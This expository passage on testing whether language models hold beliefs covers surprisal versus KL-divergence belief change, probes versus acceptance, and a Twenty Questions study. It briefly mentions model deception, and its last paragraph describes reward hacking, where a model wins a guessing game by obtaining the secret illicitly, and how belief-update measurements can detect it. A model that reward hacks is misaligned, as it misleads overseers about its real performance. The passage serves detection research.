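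The uniformity criterion requires a model to represent truth in the same way across subjects, such as geography and arithmetic. Surprisal is calculated with the same formula in every subject, but the model's output probabilities cannot show whether the model itself represents truth in the same way.

To show that a model uses a belief, the tester has to show that a representation of truth helped to produce the model's probabilities. It is not enough that the model writes from the same probabilities that give its surprisal. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine pushing a model's activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood. If the model then recommended a newspaper instead of an umbrella for a walk in the rain, that would be evidence that it had been using the belief. Such effects are harder to predict when the model's aim is unknown, since accurate beliefs are as useful for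 deceiving someone as for informing them.

Schwitzgebel would not require this intervention, because for him it does not matter what produces the dispositions. Someone who accepts his view needs to test a model in many situations but never has to look inside it. Herrmann and Levinstein prefer to look inside because they consider a model's behaviour too limited to show stable beliefs. Their argument is weaker now than it was in 2024, because models now work as agents and their actions provide much more evidence.

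Friedman and Duede doubt that probes alone can establish belief. People sometimes accept a claim for practical purposes without believing it, as a lawyer might accept a client's account for the length of a trial. An internal state of a model could guide its output, apply across subjects and be fairly coherent, and still be acceptance. Acceptance varies with what is at stake, while belief responds to evidence. A surprise test could vary the stakes and the evidence separately. If telling a model that an error would have serious consequences changed its surprisal as much as giving it new evidence did, the expectation would look more like acceptance.

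### Surprise and change of belief

Responding to evidence means changing one's expectations afterwards, which surprisal does not measure. Suppose someone thinks there is a 1 in 8 chance that their lost keys are in the car, and otherwise expects them to be in the house. A note from a housemate says "Your keys are in teh car". The typo is very improbable but doesn't change where the person expects to find the keys. They learn where the keys are from the word "car", which is less improbable.

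The usual measure of how much a belief has changed is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ after × log₂(after / before)

Here "before" and "after" are the probabilities of each possibility before and after the new word, and the sum runs over all the possibilities. Suppose "teh" has a probability of 1/1,024 wherever the keys are. Suppose also that the housemate would write "car" half the time if the keys were in the car, and never if they were in the house:

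| Word | Surprisal | Change of belief (D) | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| "teh" | 10 bits | 0 bits | 10 bits |
| "car" | 4 bits | 3 bits | 1 bit |

*Syntactic Belief Update as the Driver of Garden Path Processing Difficulty* (2026) explains the remainder as the surprisal that the word would still have, on average, for a reader who had already updated their beliefs. Here the remainder for "car" is 1 bit, because the housemate might have chosen another word. The remainder is never negative, so surprisal is an upper limit on the change of belief, but we can't tell from surprisal alone how close the change came to that limit.

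Psycholinguists have often treated surprisal and belief change as the same. *Towards a Similarity-adjusted Surprisal Theory* (2024) restates Levy's 2008 proof that, under standard assumptions, a word's surprisal equals the change in a reader's beliefs about the sentence's meaning. The remainder, which is surprisal minus belief change, is zero if each possible meaning already determines the word. Typing errors break this condition because the same meaning can be written with or without the error.

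Vigly, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *When unpredictable does not mean difficult to process*, used typing errors to test whether surprisal or the size of a reader's belief change better explains how people read. They estimated both from a model of a reader who tries to work out what the writer intended. Reading times matched the predictions based on belief change, not those based on surprisal. An earlier study, *Character-based Surprisal as a Model of Reading Difficulty* (2019), had found that surprisal also predicts reading times in text with errors. But it compared surprisal with the errors to surprisal without them, not to a measure of belief change, so the two results can both be right.

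Two equally surprising endings may be very different as evidence of what a model believes. One may contradict what the model expected about the world, while the other is merely badly written. A tester can check which is which by continuing the text. If the model has registered that the keys are in the car, a later sentence in which someone walks out to the driveway should become less surprising. A typo such as "teh" should not change how surprising that sentence is.

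Changes of belief are easier to follow when evidence arrives in stages. *Measuring Belief Updates in Curious Agents* (2025) does this with the game Twenty Questions, in which a player asks questions to identify a secret. After each turn, the researchers looked up the log-probability that the model gave to the true answer. The gain from a turn is

G = log₂ p(true answer, after) − log₂ p(true answer, before)

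If the secret is an owl and learning that it is a bird raises the model's probability for "owl" from 1/1,000 to 1/100, the gain is 3.3 bits. G can be negative, unlike D, so it shows whether a belief improved. A model that became confident of "penguin" would have a large D and probably a negative G.

The Qwen3 models in the study updated their beliefs poorly, even when the researchers controlled for the quality of the questions. Further training taught models to make coherent updates that they could not make before. The original models may not have taken in the answers, or they may have needed to reason in writing before the answers affected the probability they assigned to the secret.

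The same measurements helped detect reward hacking, in which a model earns reward in training without doing the task as intended. In a guessing game, for example, a model might keep winning even though the answers to its questions never raise the probability it assigns to the secret. It would then probably be getting the secret some other way.
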